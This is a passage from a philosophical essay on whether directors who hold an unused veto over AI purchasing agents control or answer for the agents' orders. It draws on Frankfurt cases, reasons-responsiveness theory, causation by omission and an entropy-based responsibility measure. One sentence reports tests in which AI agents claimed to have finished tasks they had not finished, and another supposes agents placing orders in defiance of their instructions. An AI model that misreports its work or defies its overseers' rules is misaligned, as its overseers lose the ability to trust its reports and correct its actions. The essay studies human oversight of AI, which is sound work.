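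The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity, when precautions against that type of harm were possible. They developed this account for one person supervising AI agents and acknowledge that it needs more work before it covers several people sharing oversight, so its application to three directors is tentative.

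But a small change to Frankfurt's story suggests that the basic point is right. Suppose Black runs a security firm and has assigned Jones to protect Smith. Jones poisons Smith while Black, who could stop him, watches on a screen and does nothing. Black has no more control over Jones than in the original story, but he now has a duty. He plainly has to answer for the death, and it would be absurd for him to plead that he never needed to intervene. The parity argument fails for the directors because they have a duty, as this Black does, while the original Black was a stranger.

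Black could presumably have used his power over Jones to save Smith. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: enough causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. According to the paper, the first three together are sufficient for moral responsibility. Black has all three, so he may well be responsible for letting Smith die, although Jones killed him.

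The second premise of the parity argument is therefore defensible only if it means that Black is not responsible *as the killer*. On that reading, the argument shows that the directors are not responsible for placing the orders, but nobody supposed they had placed them. It leaves open whether the directors are responsible for allowing the orders.

### Frankfurt against Frankfurt

A defender of the directors might want to cite both of Frankfurt's stories, the driver to show that the directors control purchasing and Black to show that the agents alone are responsible for the orders. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that the ideas behind the two stories are incompatible.

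According to Frankfurt's 1978 theory, a movement is a person's action only if it is under that person's guidance, which requires being able to adjust or stop it. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones could do neither. The killing would then be Black's action, not Jones's, and blaming Jones would be like blaming a policeman's baton. But Frankfurt's 1969 argument depends on Jones killing Smith whether or not Black intervenes, since that is supposed to be why Jones could not avoid killing him. Di Nucci adds that the point doesn't rest on the guidance theory alone, because most people would find it natural to say that a man under Black's direct control isn't acting.

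Di Nucci had already replied to this kind of objection in *Frankfurt counterexample defended*. The philosopher Brendan Larvor had argued that Jones has an alternative because he would not be the killer if Black intervened. Di Nucci agreed that Jones would not be the killer but denied that he would have *avoided* killing. If the planet had imploded just before Di Nucci wrote a certain sentence, he would not have written it, but he would not have avoided writing it either. You avoid doing something only if it is up to you that you don't do it. Black's intervention may depend on a twitch, which Jones cannot control.

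In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci now takes the other side. He argues that the twitch doesn't matter, because Black's intervention isn't the reason Jones doesn't kill Smith. Jones was going to do something else anyway, so he still would not have killed Smith if Black had stayed at home. The only difference is that Smith would have lived. Di Nucci thinks this counts towards saying that Jones avoided killing him.

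The earlier reply seems stronger. When the twitch occurs, Jones has not yet decided anything, and being about to decide is a weak reason to credit him with avoiding a murder. In *Avoiding and Alternate Possibilities*, Di Nucci (2014) defended Frankfurt's counterexample again, against Greg Janzen, who had argued that Jones does avoid the killing.

The dispute applies less to a veto, because the directors can cancel an order without taking over the agents. The agents still chose the bankrupt supplier and placed the order, and the directors only prevented it from taking effect. A veto is closer to a limited intervention that Di Nucci considers, in which Black grabs the steering wheel just long enough to make Jones take the right exit and then lets him drive on. Di Nucci objects that Jones, who wanted to go elsewhere, would turn back at the next opportunity, so Black would have to keep grabbing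 the wheel until he was in effect driving.

The directors could have the same trouble. If the agents responded to a cancellation by choosing another failing supplier, the directors would have to cancel again, and purchasing would soon take up most of their time. A veto can remain on standby only if the agents usually make acceptable choices or learn from being overruled.

Di Nucci suggests in a footnote that Black takes part even while he waits, which threatens the parity argument more directly. If Black takes part because he can still correct or inhibit what Jones does, then the directors also took part in every purchase. That conflicts with Frankfurt's remark that everything happened as it would have without Black. The conflict disappears if we distinguish control from authorship. Black can control whether Smith dies without being a second killer, just as the editor who changes nothing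 can control the text without being a second author.

### Prediction and mere presence

Black has to use the twitch to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Robert Kane and David Widerker built a dilemma on this requirement. If the twitch guarantees the decision, then earlier events determine what Jones does, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If the twitch only usually predicts the decision, Jones might still decide otherwise, so he has an alternative after all. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offered a new example designed to avoid these objections.

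The directors have 24 hours after the agents place an order to judge it, so they don't need a twitch to predict what the agents will do. The dilemma would matter more if the company replaced the directors' review with software that stopped the agents whenever they seemed about to make a bad choice. Like Black, that software would have to predict choices, and any errors would either block good orders or let bad ones through.

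Neil Levy's objection concerns Black's presence rather than his foresight. Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* retells Levy's story of Jillian, a good swimmer who sees a child drowning. Her phobia of deep water would make her panic if she tried a rescue, though she wrongly believes she could overcome it. Unknown to her, a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and would calm her fear if she tried. She doesn't try, and the child drowns. Jillian seems responsible for the death only if the neurosurgeon is standing by, because only then would a rescue have succeeded.

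Levy calls such a helper a Frankfurt enabler. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, he argues that if an idle neurosurgeon can affect what Jillian is able to do, we can't assume that an idle Black leaves Jones's abilities unchanged. Jones might then be less responsible than he would have been without Black.

Cova replies that this damages only the indirect use of Frankfurt's story, which starts with a normal case in which Jones is responsible and then adds Black, who is said to make no difference. The direct use relies on the judgement that Jones is responsible in the story as told, with no comparison. To test whether people make that judgement, Cova gave 200 participants a story about a security guard, also named Jones, who steals a car. A Mr. Green has had a device implanted in Jones's brain that would have made him steal it anyway. Of the 179 who agreed that Jones could not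 have done otherwise, 163 (91%) held him responsible. Among those who reported making no comparison with a case without Mr. Green, the figure was 89%.

This is decent evidence that the verdict on Jones is widespread, but it could still be mistaken. In *Countering Cova* (2014), Levy maintained that the cases were "still broken". According to Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Levy thinks people's intuitions are inconsistent because they accept that an idle bystander can add to someone's capacities but not that one can take them away. The survey also does not support the parity argument's claim about Black, because Cova did not ask whether Mr. Green was responsible.

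Another of Cova's suggestions bears more directly on the directors. He thinks the neurosurgeon may change what Jillian *omits* to do without giving her a new ability. When the neurosurgeon is absent, she would have failed to save the child, so she omits only to try. When he is present, she omits to save the child. Jones's case is different because he acts, and what he does depends only on the actual course of events.

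If Cova is right, the parity argument applies a verdict about an action to an omission. The directors' part in each purchase is that they didn't stop it, and what that omission amounts to depends on what would have happened if they had tried. Directors who let a bad order through are in the same position as Jillian on the beach.

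## Would the process have responded to different reasons?

Because of Black, Jones cannot avoid killing Smith. But Jones acts on his own reasons, and if he had seen a strong reason to spare Smith, the same deliberation might have led him to decide against the killing, at which point Black would have stepped in. Fischer thinks this sensitivity to reasons is a large part of what makes Jones responsible. He developed the idea with the philosopher Mark Ravizza in a 1998 book, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later based their account of human control over machines on it. Applying the theory to the purchasing company would mean asking whether the process behind an order would have produced a different result if there had been good reason for one.

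### Fischer and Ravizza's theory

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. Someone with *regulative control* could have chosen and acted differently. *Guidance control* depends on how the action actually came about, and a person can have it without any alternative. Jones has guidance control of the killing but lacks regulative control. (Frankfurt's coasting driver "guides" his car in a different sense, which requires that he be able to change its course.) The attentive directors have regulative control over whether an order goes through. Whether they also have guidance control depends on the process that produced the order.

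According to the theory, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from that person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. Responsiveness consists of *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions.

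*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) illustrates the theory with someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket. To find out whether the buyer is receptive to reasons, we imagine a different price while keeping their way of making decisions the same. Suppose they would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, but would not have seen anything wrong with $6 million. Then they can recognise a reason, but the pattern is so baffling that it is hard to hold them responsible for the purchase.

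How responsive must a mechanism be? There are three standards to choose from:

- *Strong responsiveness*: if there were sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it. This is too strict. Someone who knows she should save the $50 for rent and buys the ticket anyway fails the test, but she is surely responsible.
- *Weak responsiveness*: there is at least one possible situation in which the person would act differently because of a sufficient reason to do so. This is too lenient, because the buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million passes.
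- *Moderate responsiveness*: the person would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation.

Fischer and Ravizza chose moderate responsiveness, which requires much more receptivity than reactivity. They defend this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to any such reason.

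The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose fear of going outside is so severe that he hasn't left home in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have run out if the house had been on fire, so he counts as reactive, and the theory implies that he is responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this but say they would not blame him. They want to distinguish Fred's strong urge from irresistible ones. In his 2006 paper, Fischer was open to a stricter test with "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction to an extreme incentive might not be enough.

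The directors of the costly company are much like Fred. They would halt the business to prevent a loss of $600,000 but not one of $80,000. If reactivity is all of a piece, they can also react to the smaller loss. In a sense they can, because nothing prevents them from pressing the button, but they would still let an $80,000 mistake through. The spheres are more useful than the original test for deciding who controls the order.

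Todd and Tognazzini found a similar problem with receptivity. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that causing Jessica or Brian pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see that causing you pain is a reason not to slap you. If his pattern of recognition is regular enough, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not recognise the reason against it. If the pattern is too odd, the theory implies that he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he sees the reason against that. One repair they consider is to require that the person could have recognised the reason that was actually present.

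Purchasing agents could easily have such a blind spot. Suppose they respond well to price, quality and delivery times but have no access to suppliers' financial accounts. They would do well on a general test of responsiveness but still order from a firm close to bankruptcy. A company therefore needs to test responsiveness to particular kinds of reasons, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

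### Making the mechanism one's own

Guidance control also requires ownership of the mechanism. A hypnotist or brainwasher might install a mechanism that responds well to reasons, but the victim could deny that it was theirs. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, normally gradually as they grow up. They must see that their choices affect the world, accept that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment, and base both views on the evidence.

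The requirement to accept that others may fairly resent you is awkward. Mele imagined Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody is truly responsible for anything. Phil acts much as he did before, but the theory implies that he has stopped being responsible. Company directors who sincerely believed that only the AI could be blamed would likewise escape responsibility. Fischer is willing to drop this requirement and keep the other two, which seems wise.

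An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supports the same conclusion. If you decide an important matter by tossing a coin, you know you are relying on a random process and can't blame the coin for the result. The inattentive directors likewise chose to leave purchasing to the agents. The disconnected directors do worse on the requirement about evidence. They believe that pressing the button stops an order, but if nobody has tested it for two years, they have little evidence for this.

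### Tracking, and the conditionals for one order

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven broaden the theory by drawing on philosophers who argue that the mind extends beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. If that is right, a machine that people act through can be part of the mechanism that produces their actions. The mechanism behind an order could then include three directors, several AI agents and a cancel button.

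To state what responsiveness means for such a mixture, they borrow from Nozick's account of knowledge. Fischer, in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, had drawn an analogy between his own theory and Nozick's. Suppose Roger Federer is about to beat Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final when you leave the TV to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serving for the match in the old final, and turn off the TV, sure that he is this year's champion. Play resumes and he wins. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

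To fix this, Nozick requires that your belief would have been different if the facts had been different. The belief about Federer fails this test because it was right but would have been the same if the facts had been different. Two years of good orders could fail it in the same way.

Suppose the agents order $80,000 of packaging from a sound supplier, and the order goes through. Purchasing tracks the relevant reasons if all of the following are true:

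1. The supplier is sound, and the order goes through.
2. If the supplier had been about to fail, the order would not have gone through.
3. If the supplier had been sound but irrelevant details had been different, such as the day of the week, the order would still have gone through.
4. If the directors had had different reasons, for example because they had decided to stop buying plastic packaging, the order would have changed to match.

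The purchasing record can confirm only the first. A veto helps only with the second. The third excludes directors who cancel at random or out of nervousness. The fourth comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want a system to track people's reasons as well as the facts, though they don't require it to do so perfectly.

### Which process should we test?

Both theories change the reasons while keeping the process the same, so we have to decide what belongs to the process. Suppose the agents never check whether suppliers are solvent. If the process is only the agents, the second conditional is false, because they would have placed the order anyway. The veto doesn't change this, since it isn't part of the process. If the process also includes attentive directors, the conditional is true, because the directors would have cancelled the order.

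The veto's contribution is easy to calculate once we have made this choice. Let *a* be the probability that the agents themselves would avoid a failing supplier, and let *r* be, as before, the probability that the directors would stop a bad order that the agents had placed. Then the probability that the whole process responds correctly is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

If *a* is 90% and *r* is 66%, the total is about 97%, of which the veto adds nearly 7 percentage points. If the agents are blind to insolvency, *a* is zero and the total is 66%, all of it from the veto.

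Fischer and Ravizza seem committed to leaving the directors out of the mechanism. In *The Inevitable* (1992), they retell Frankfurt's story with Sam, who murders a mayor, and Jack, whose device in Sam's brain would have made Sam do it if he had wavered. If the device were part of the mechanism, the killing would not be responsive to reasons, since the mayor would die however strong Sam's reasons for mercy were. Sam would then have an excuse, which is absurd. So the device must stay outside the mechanism, since it only monitors Sam and doesn't influence what he does. Fischer calls such a device an "untriggered ensurer" in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012).

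A dormant veto is also untriggered. If that is enough to exclude it, no dormant veto can contribute to an organization's responsiveness, however alert its holders are.

But we exclude Jack's device because we can explain why Sam fired without mentioning it. We can likewise explain why the agents *placed* the packaging order without mentioning the directors. We can't fully explain why the order *went through*, because it was open to cancellation for 24 hours and the directors read it and let it stand. (Whether such facts about what would have happened matter in themselves, or only as evidence about the actual process, is a further dispute.)

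This suggests some criteria for deciding what to test.

**The answer depends on which outcome is in question.** In Fischer and Ravizza's example, Joan can deflect a missile to a different district of Washington but can't keep it from hitting the city. She may be responsible for which district it hits, but not for its hitting Washington. The directors, by contrast, can stop an order but don't choose the supplier. The process that selects a sound supplier therefore consists of the agents, while the process that lets an order through may include the directors.

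**The process should include only people and devices that play a regular part in producing that outcome.** Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's framework, a "system" includes the social arrangements around the technology. For a self-driving car, it can include traffic law and the political institutions behind it. That definition is sensible for designing roads, but too broad for finding out what a veto does. If we include everyone who might have intervened, we bring back the bank's staff and the hackers. The process includes directors who review each order and an automatic warning that checks each payment, but not a person who could look and never does.

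When we imagine different facts, we should keep the process as it is. The inattentive directors don't read orders, so we can't assume they would have read a bad one unless something about it would have alerted them.

An assessment of whether a process would have responded to different reasons should include the connections between its parts, because responsiveness can depend on more than what is inside the decision-maker. *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* (Cyr and Tognazzini, 2024) discusses a story that Yishai Cohen used to test whether internal features alone determine responsiveness. In Zoe's world, people can kill by willing somebody's death, and the victim can survive by willing the attempt to fail. Young Zoe saves herself from an attacker who is her own older self, visiting from the future. She could not have let herself die, because then her attacker would never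 have existed. If the attacker is instead an unrelated woman called Amy, young Zoe could have let herself die, though nothing inside her is different.

Cyr and Tognazzini reply that we should test Zoe's way of making decisions rather than Zoe herself. The same kind of deliberation might lead her to sacrifice herself for her community in a war, so it is responsive to reasons no matter who attacks her. By this reasoning, the attentive and the disconnected directors have equally responsive judgement, because they differ only in how a button is wired.

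That is the right result for their judgement but the wrong one for the order. An example from Fischer's 2012 paper helps explain why. John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help, unaware that sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. Fischer thinks the sharks don't affect whether John is responsible for anything at all, but they can affect what he is responsible for, and it seems that he is not responsible for failing to save the child. The broken button is like the sharks. It has no bearing on the quality of the directors' thinking, but any test of whether the order would have gone through has to include it.

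### The four companies again

Suppose the agents in all four companies avoid 90% of failing suppliers, and that directors who are attentive, able and willing to act stop 66% of the rest. The third column of the table shows how often each company would avoid a failing supplier. The last column shows what would happen if the agents lost the ability to recognise insolvency, perhaps after a software update.

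| Company | What can stop an order from a failing supplier | Agents avoid 90% | Agents avoid none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Agents and directors | 97% | 66% |
| Inattentive | Agents | 90% | 0% |
| Disconnected | Agents | 90% | 0% |
| Costly, loss below $500,000 | Agents | 90% | 0% |
| Costly, loss above $500,000 | Agents and directors | 97% | 66% |

The update reveals how different the companies are, although they perform almost equally while the agents work well. The gap is then seven percentage points, and somebody might reasonably wonder whether that is worth the directors' time. Before the update, the inattentive company was responsive to reasons only because its agents were.

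The attentive company's figures may be too optimistic. The failing suppliers that good agents miss are probably those with plausible accounts, and directors will also find these suppliers hard to spot. A company that measured *r* by planting obvious mistakes would overestimate what its veto adds.

### Tracking without a veto, and a veto without tracking

Tracking doesn't require a veto, so a company with no cancel button could satisfy all four conditionals. Its agents would only have to follow the directors' current purchasing policy closely and switch away from any supplier whose finances deteriorated.

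However, the directors must have some way to get a change of mind through to the agents. Suppose the company had trained the agents on the directors' preferences from two years ago and then locked the system. The orders would match what the directors wanted as long as their preferences stayed the same. But the fourth conditional would be false, because a change in those preferences would have no effect on the orders.

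A veto is one way for the directors to act on a change of mind, though a crude one. When they cancel an order, the agents learn that something is wrong with it but not what the directors would have preferred. The directors can explain what they want in a written policy, but that doesn't help with an order the agents have already placed by mistake.

Conversely, a process can be subject to a veto without tracking reasons. Agents that always choose the first acceptable supplier in alphabetical order respond to hardly any of the company's reasons, and giving three inattentive directors a working veto would not change that. Attentive directors may not help either. If they cancel orders because they dislike a supplier's accent, the orders will depend on the directors' decisions but not on anything that makes an order good or bad.

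### Whose reasons, and of what kind?

The director who dislikes accents does have a reason for cancelling, in the sense that something moves him to do it. Philosophers call this a *motivating* reason. A *normative* reason is a consideration that actually counts for or against an action, whether or not it moves anybody. Baum and colleagues report that the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has argued that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, rather than whatever happens to move the person in charge.

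This matters because using a veto can make tracking worse. Suppose the agents choose the best packaging firm, and a director cancels the order to give his brother-in-law the business. Purchasing then responds more to the director's actual motives but less to the reasons that ought to guide him.

Veluwenkamp's requirement is hard to reconcile with some of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say. They count the commander's weapon as under meaningful human control even though she uses it for an unlawful attack, and in that case the weapon follows her purpose. The corrupt director also seems to control the packaging order, which is why people would complain about him. Normative reasons seem better suited to judging whether purchasing is under the *right kind* of control than to finding out who controls it.

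Veluwenkamp also raised a difficulty for his own position. Some normative reasons may apply to everyone. On many consequentialist theories, for instance, everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. A stranger would then have as much reason as a director to prevent the waste of $80,000, so showing that purchasing tracks this reason would not single out the directors as the people responsible.

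Baum and colleagues answer by appealing to roles again. The reasons a system should track are those that come with someone's role, such as a director's reasons to protect the company's money. This makes the directors relevant again, but only because their role already identifies them. Tracking shows only whether the system serves the reasons that go with that role. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer restricts the framework to cases where somebody has such a role.

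Kozlovski adds that reasons often don't settle what to do. For example, the directors' reasons don't determine which of the 50 acceptable packaging firms should get an order, so tracking can't explain that choice. One such choice hardly matters, but the agents make thousands of them.

### Oversight before the agents act

Choices that are harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody wanted. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, an AI secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each asked for it and has a good reason to see it, but the head of the research group would never have allowed it to be shared so widely. Similarly, if purchasing agents choose the cheapest sound supplier every time, one firm might end up providing 80% of the company's packaging, and a director who read every order carefully could still find no reason to cancel any of them.

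Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *proximal* reasons, which concern the action at hand, from *distal* reasons, such as long-term plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction while failing to serve its owner's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. Human employees pick up distal reasons through training and office life, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters. They argue that nobody can rely on AI agents to learn this way, so the person in charge has to state these reasons before the agents start work.

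The statement, which they call a *normative agenda*, has four kinds of content. For the purchasing company it might look like this:

- *Purposes*: keep the warehouse stocked at a reasonable price.
- *Limits on authority*: never pay more than $50,000 in advance.
- *Considerations to weigh*: prefer several suppliers to one, even at a slightly higher cost.
- *Escalation triggers*: ask a director before buying from a firm whose credit rating has fallen, or before any firm's share of the packaging passes 30%.

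The directors would then inspect the agents' work, notice what the agenda had left out, and revise it. Baum and colleagues expect these revisions to continue indefinitely, because people can't list everything they care about at the start and often discover some of it only when they see it neglected.

They present this as a complement to intervention, and the escalation triggers connect the two. The triggers would save the directors time, but they would also cap *r*. If the triggers caught 80% of bad orders and the directors read nothing else, the directors could stop at most 80%, however good their judgement was.

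The agents may also fail to follow the agenda. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which working AI agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. So some triggers, like the bank's warnings about failing suppliers, should not depend on the agents. The payment system, for example, could hold any advance payment over $50,000 until a director approved it.

This means a standing veto is needed less often, but directors still need it for orders that the agenda should have prohibited but didn't, and for orders that the agents place in defiance of the agenda. Inspection would also find these orders, but perhaps only after the company had paid for a year's packaging. A director can prevent that loss by vetoing the order within 24 hours, if something brings it to their attention.

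But a veto is a poor substitute for setting the agenda. Directors who saw the supplier heading toward an 80% share could cancel its next order, but the agents would probably choose the same firm again the following week. Baum and colleagues hold that if a high-risk system needs advance oversight and nobody can yet make that oversight work, companies should postpone using the system. A reliable cancel button would not remove that objection, because cancelling one order cannot correct a pattern spread over thousands of individually acceptable orders.

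## The objection that only what actually happens counts

Every test of the directors so far has concerned what they would have done if the agents had placed a bad order. Some philosophers would object that only what actually happens determines who is in control. The agents chose the company's suppliers, and the directors did nothing about any of the 240,000 orders actually placed.

The objection can be set out like this:

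1. Whether somebody controls an outcome, or is responsible for it, depends only on what produced the outcome.
2. A veto that nobody used didn't produce anything.
3. So an unused veto gives its holder neither control nor responsibility.

The first premise generalises Frankfurt's reason for ignoring Black when we judge Jones. Fischer defends a principle of this kind, using the philosopher David Palmer's formulation: if a fact plays no part in the causal explanation of what a person did, it has no bearing on that person's moral responsibility.

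The philosopher Carolina Sartorio holds that freedom depends only on actual causes, but one of her own examples is a problem for Palmer's principle. A runaway train is heading for a victim tied to the track, and the line divides in two and rejoins before it reaches the victim. A man who wants the victim dead believes that a piece of the main track is missing, which would derail the train, so he switches the train to the side track. It kills the victim. If the piece really was missing, he is responsible for the death. If somebody had already repaired the main track, the victim would have died anyway, and Sartorio thinks the man is then responsible for acting with a bad intention but not for the death. On this view, his responsibility for the death depends on the condition of a stretch of track that the train never touches in either version.

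Fischer gives the same answer he gave about the sharks near the drowning child, that idle facts can affect which things a person is responsible for. This seems reasonable, but it leaves the objection with little support, because the objector wants to show that the directors aren't responsible for particular orders.

Frankfurt's story does even less for the claim about control, since Black has control without producing anything.

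The second premise is false if the agents choose more carefully because they expect a veto. If they would have placed the same orders anyway, whether the veto produced anything depends on what counts as part of the actual sequence of events, and defenders of actual-sequence views disagree about that.

### Dispositions and missing reasons

Fischer and Ravizza count dispositions as part of the actual sequence. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, even if nobody ever drops it, and we describe its fragility by saying what would happen if somebody did. Similarly, imagining Jones facing a strong reason for mercy matters only because it shows what his actual deliberation was like.

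On this version, if the attentive directors' reading of the orders was part of the process that let the orders through, its sensitivity to bad orders counts, even though no bad order came along to reveal it. The inattentive directors had only a veto button, and nothing they did with the orders was sensitive in this way.

Sartorio (2018), in *Replies to Critics*, objects that Fischer and Ravizza have given up Frankfurt's original insight, because they let facts about other situations count even when those facts don't help explain the action. In an example from her 2016 book *Causation and Free Will*, Frank shoots his enemy out of revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that the man had five children to support. Insensitive Frank shoots a similar enemy for the same reason, and would have done so regardless of any children. Fischer and Ravizza's theory treats the two differently,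 but their actions seem to have had the same causes.

Sartorio's solution is to count absences among the causes. She thinks people respond to the absence of reasons as well as to their presence. A careful driver who keeps a steady speed is responding partly to the road ahead and partly to the fact that no ambulance is coming. Likewise, the absence of dependent children was among the causes of Frank's decision but not of Insensitive Frank's, so the two decisions had different causal histories after all.

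This fits the attentive directors well. They left the packaging order alone partly because its supplier showed no signs of insolvency. The inattentive directors left the same kind of order alone, but the lack of warning signs was not part of the reason, since they would not have noticed any.

If absences count as causes, every action has too many causes. As Graham, Law and Nagashima (2018) note in their review of *Causation and Free Will*, the fact that aliens didn't invade the Earth becomes a small part of the explanation of why someone went to work. Sartorio's fallback is a substitute for causation proposed by the philosopher Phil Dowe. A missing sprinkler "quasi-causes" a fire if something else caused the fire and a sprinkler would have put it out, while a missing stuffed animal does not, because a stuffed animal would have made no difference. This substitute relies on facts about what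 would have happened, which Sartorio accepts provided they matter only by helping to settle what actually caused or explained the behaviour.

By this point the two sides are close. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) warns that the dispute over what counts as "actual" could become verbal, and asks instead whether a disposition that never showed itself can explain anything. If a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility seems irrelevant. The paper's answer draws on the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Saying that Frank would have responded to news of the children tells us that he acted on an ordinary belief that was open to evidence, whereas Insensitive Frank's belief was fixed.

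In the company's case, the claim that the directors would have cancelled a bad order gives information about a judgement they actually made. They believed that the packaging supplier was sound, and they would have changed their minds if its accounts had been poor. The inattentive directors may also have believed that everything was fine, but nothing in the orders could have changed that belief.

### Reading an order and leaving it alone

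A sceptic can accept that the attentive directors read the orders but still deny that their reading made any difference, because the packaging order would have gone through even if they had taken the day off.

This is true of a veto, though not of every kind of review. If the bank held each payment until a director released it, the director's approval would be an obvious cause of the purchase. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, holds that stopping something that is already preventing an outcome is a way of causing the outcome, but stopping it before it starts is not. Releasing a payment causes the purchase in this sense because it ends a hold that is already in place. Reassuring accounts only keep the directors from starting to cancel. If Skow is right, the supplier's good accounts didn't cause the order to go through, even though the directors read them.

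However, the order went through partly because nobody cancelled it, and the two companies had different reasons for not cancelling. In the attentive company, the directors read the order and found nothing wrong, while in the inattentive company nobody was looking. This is a difference in what actually happened, and explaining it doesn't require the hypothetical bankrupt supplier.

Sartorio's treatment of omissions complicates this answer. She discusses Pete, who sees an attack and decides not to phone the police. She distinguishes his decision not to pick up the phone from his failure to decide to pick it up, and argues that only the failure explains why he didn't call. By the same reasoning, the attentive directors' failure to decide to cancel an order explains why they didn't cancel it, and their judgement that the order was fine doesn't. The inattentive directors also failed to decide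 to cancel. But the two groups failed to decide for different reasons, so they still differ at an earlier step in the explanation.

The disconnected company is harder for the sceptic. Graham, Law and Nagashima describe a pair of Sartorio's cases in which a witness to a beating is too frightened and lazy to call the police. The phone works in the first case, but in the second the lines are down and the witness doesn't know it. The witness sees, thinks and does the same things in both. Yet Sartorio holds that the police get no call in the first case because the witness didn't pick up the phone, and in the second because the lines are down. Similarly, a child doesn't cause his failure to reach the sky by not bothering to jump.

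If this is right, the second premise needs revising. The attentive directors' inaction is a cause of each purchase and the disconnected directors' inaction isn't, purely because of how the button is wired. So an unused veto can affect what caused an outcome, even on a theory that counts only actual causes and whatever underlies them.

The inattentive directors also have a working button, so their inaction was a cause of the order too. Being one of the causes of an order is therefore not enough for control. The attentive directors have a better claim to control because of why they held back.

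### Backup causes

In *Causation As Influence*, David Lewis considers cases where two things could each have brought about an effect but only one did. He calls the one that did a *preempting cause* and the other a *preempted alternative*, or backup. Suppose an assassin shoots a victim while a second assassin waits to shoot if the first loses his nerve. Only the first assassin killed the victim, and the second was a backup.

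Such cases show that causing an outcome is different from being what it depends on. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins gives the simple test that many people would start from, by which Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter if the bottle wouldn't have shattered without it. The first assassin fails this test because the victim would have died anyway, but he is plainly the killer.

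The directors are a backup for *avoiding* bad suppliers, not for making purchases, since their intervention would have prevented a purchase. Suppose a failing firm offered the agents a low price ten times in two years, and they refused every time. The agents' refusals kept the firm out. The attentive directors would have stopped an order if the agents had accepted, but they never had to.

The objector is right that the agents, not the directors, deserve the credit for protecting the company from the failing firm. But the directors can still claim that the company's safety did not rest on the agents alone. If the agents had made one mistake, the firm would have had a 34% chance of keeping the order in the attentive company, taking *r* as 66%, and a 100% chance in the inattentive one. A preempted backup makes an outcome more secure without producing it, and that security is a large part of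 what people want from control.

The directors may even deserve some causal credit. Sartorio denies that Pete's situation involves preemption if an accomplice of the attacker stands ready to cut the phone line. She thinks Pete's failure to call and the accomplice's readiness together cause the outcome. A company's not buying from a firm is also an omission, so on her analysis the directors' readiness might be part of the cause. Her account of omissions is contested, but the directors' claim to have made the company safer doesn't depend on it.

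### Measuring the human share

Engineers have tried to put a number on how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, base theirs on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Their measure is

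Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is what the whole system does, and *H*(*Z*) is how uncertain we are about it beforehand. *Y* is everything the automated part has sensed, worked out and selected, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is how uncertain we remain about *Z* once we know *Y*. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The score is 1 if knowing *Y* doesn't reduce our uncertainty about *Z* at all, and 0 if it removes all of it.

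Suppose the purchasing agents consider 20,000 possible purchases a month, order half of them and reject the rest. We must include the rejected ones because, if we counted only the orders the agents placed, every one would have gone through and the formula would divide zero by zero. Suppose also that nothing in the agents' data predicts which orders the directors will cancel.

| What the directors do | Uncertainty left, in bits | Total uncertainty, in bits | Human share |
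|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel nothing | 0 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Cancel 1 order in 100 at random | 0.040 | 1.000 | 4% |
| Cancel 66% of bad orders, after an update makes 10% of orders bad | 0.175 | 0.997 | 18% |

For the second row, the uncertainty about an order the agents have placed is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.081 bits. There is no uncertainty about a purchase they have rejected, so the average is half that, or about 0.04 bits.

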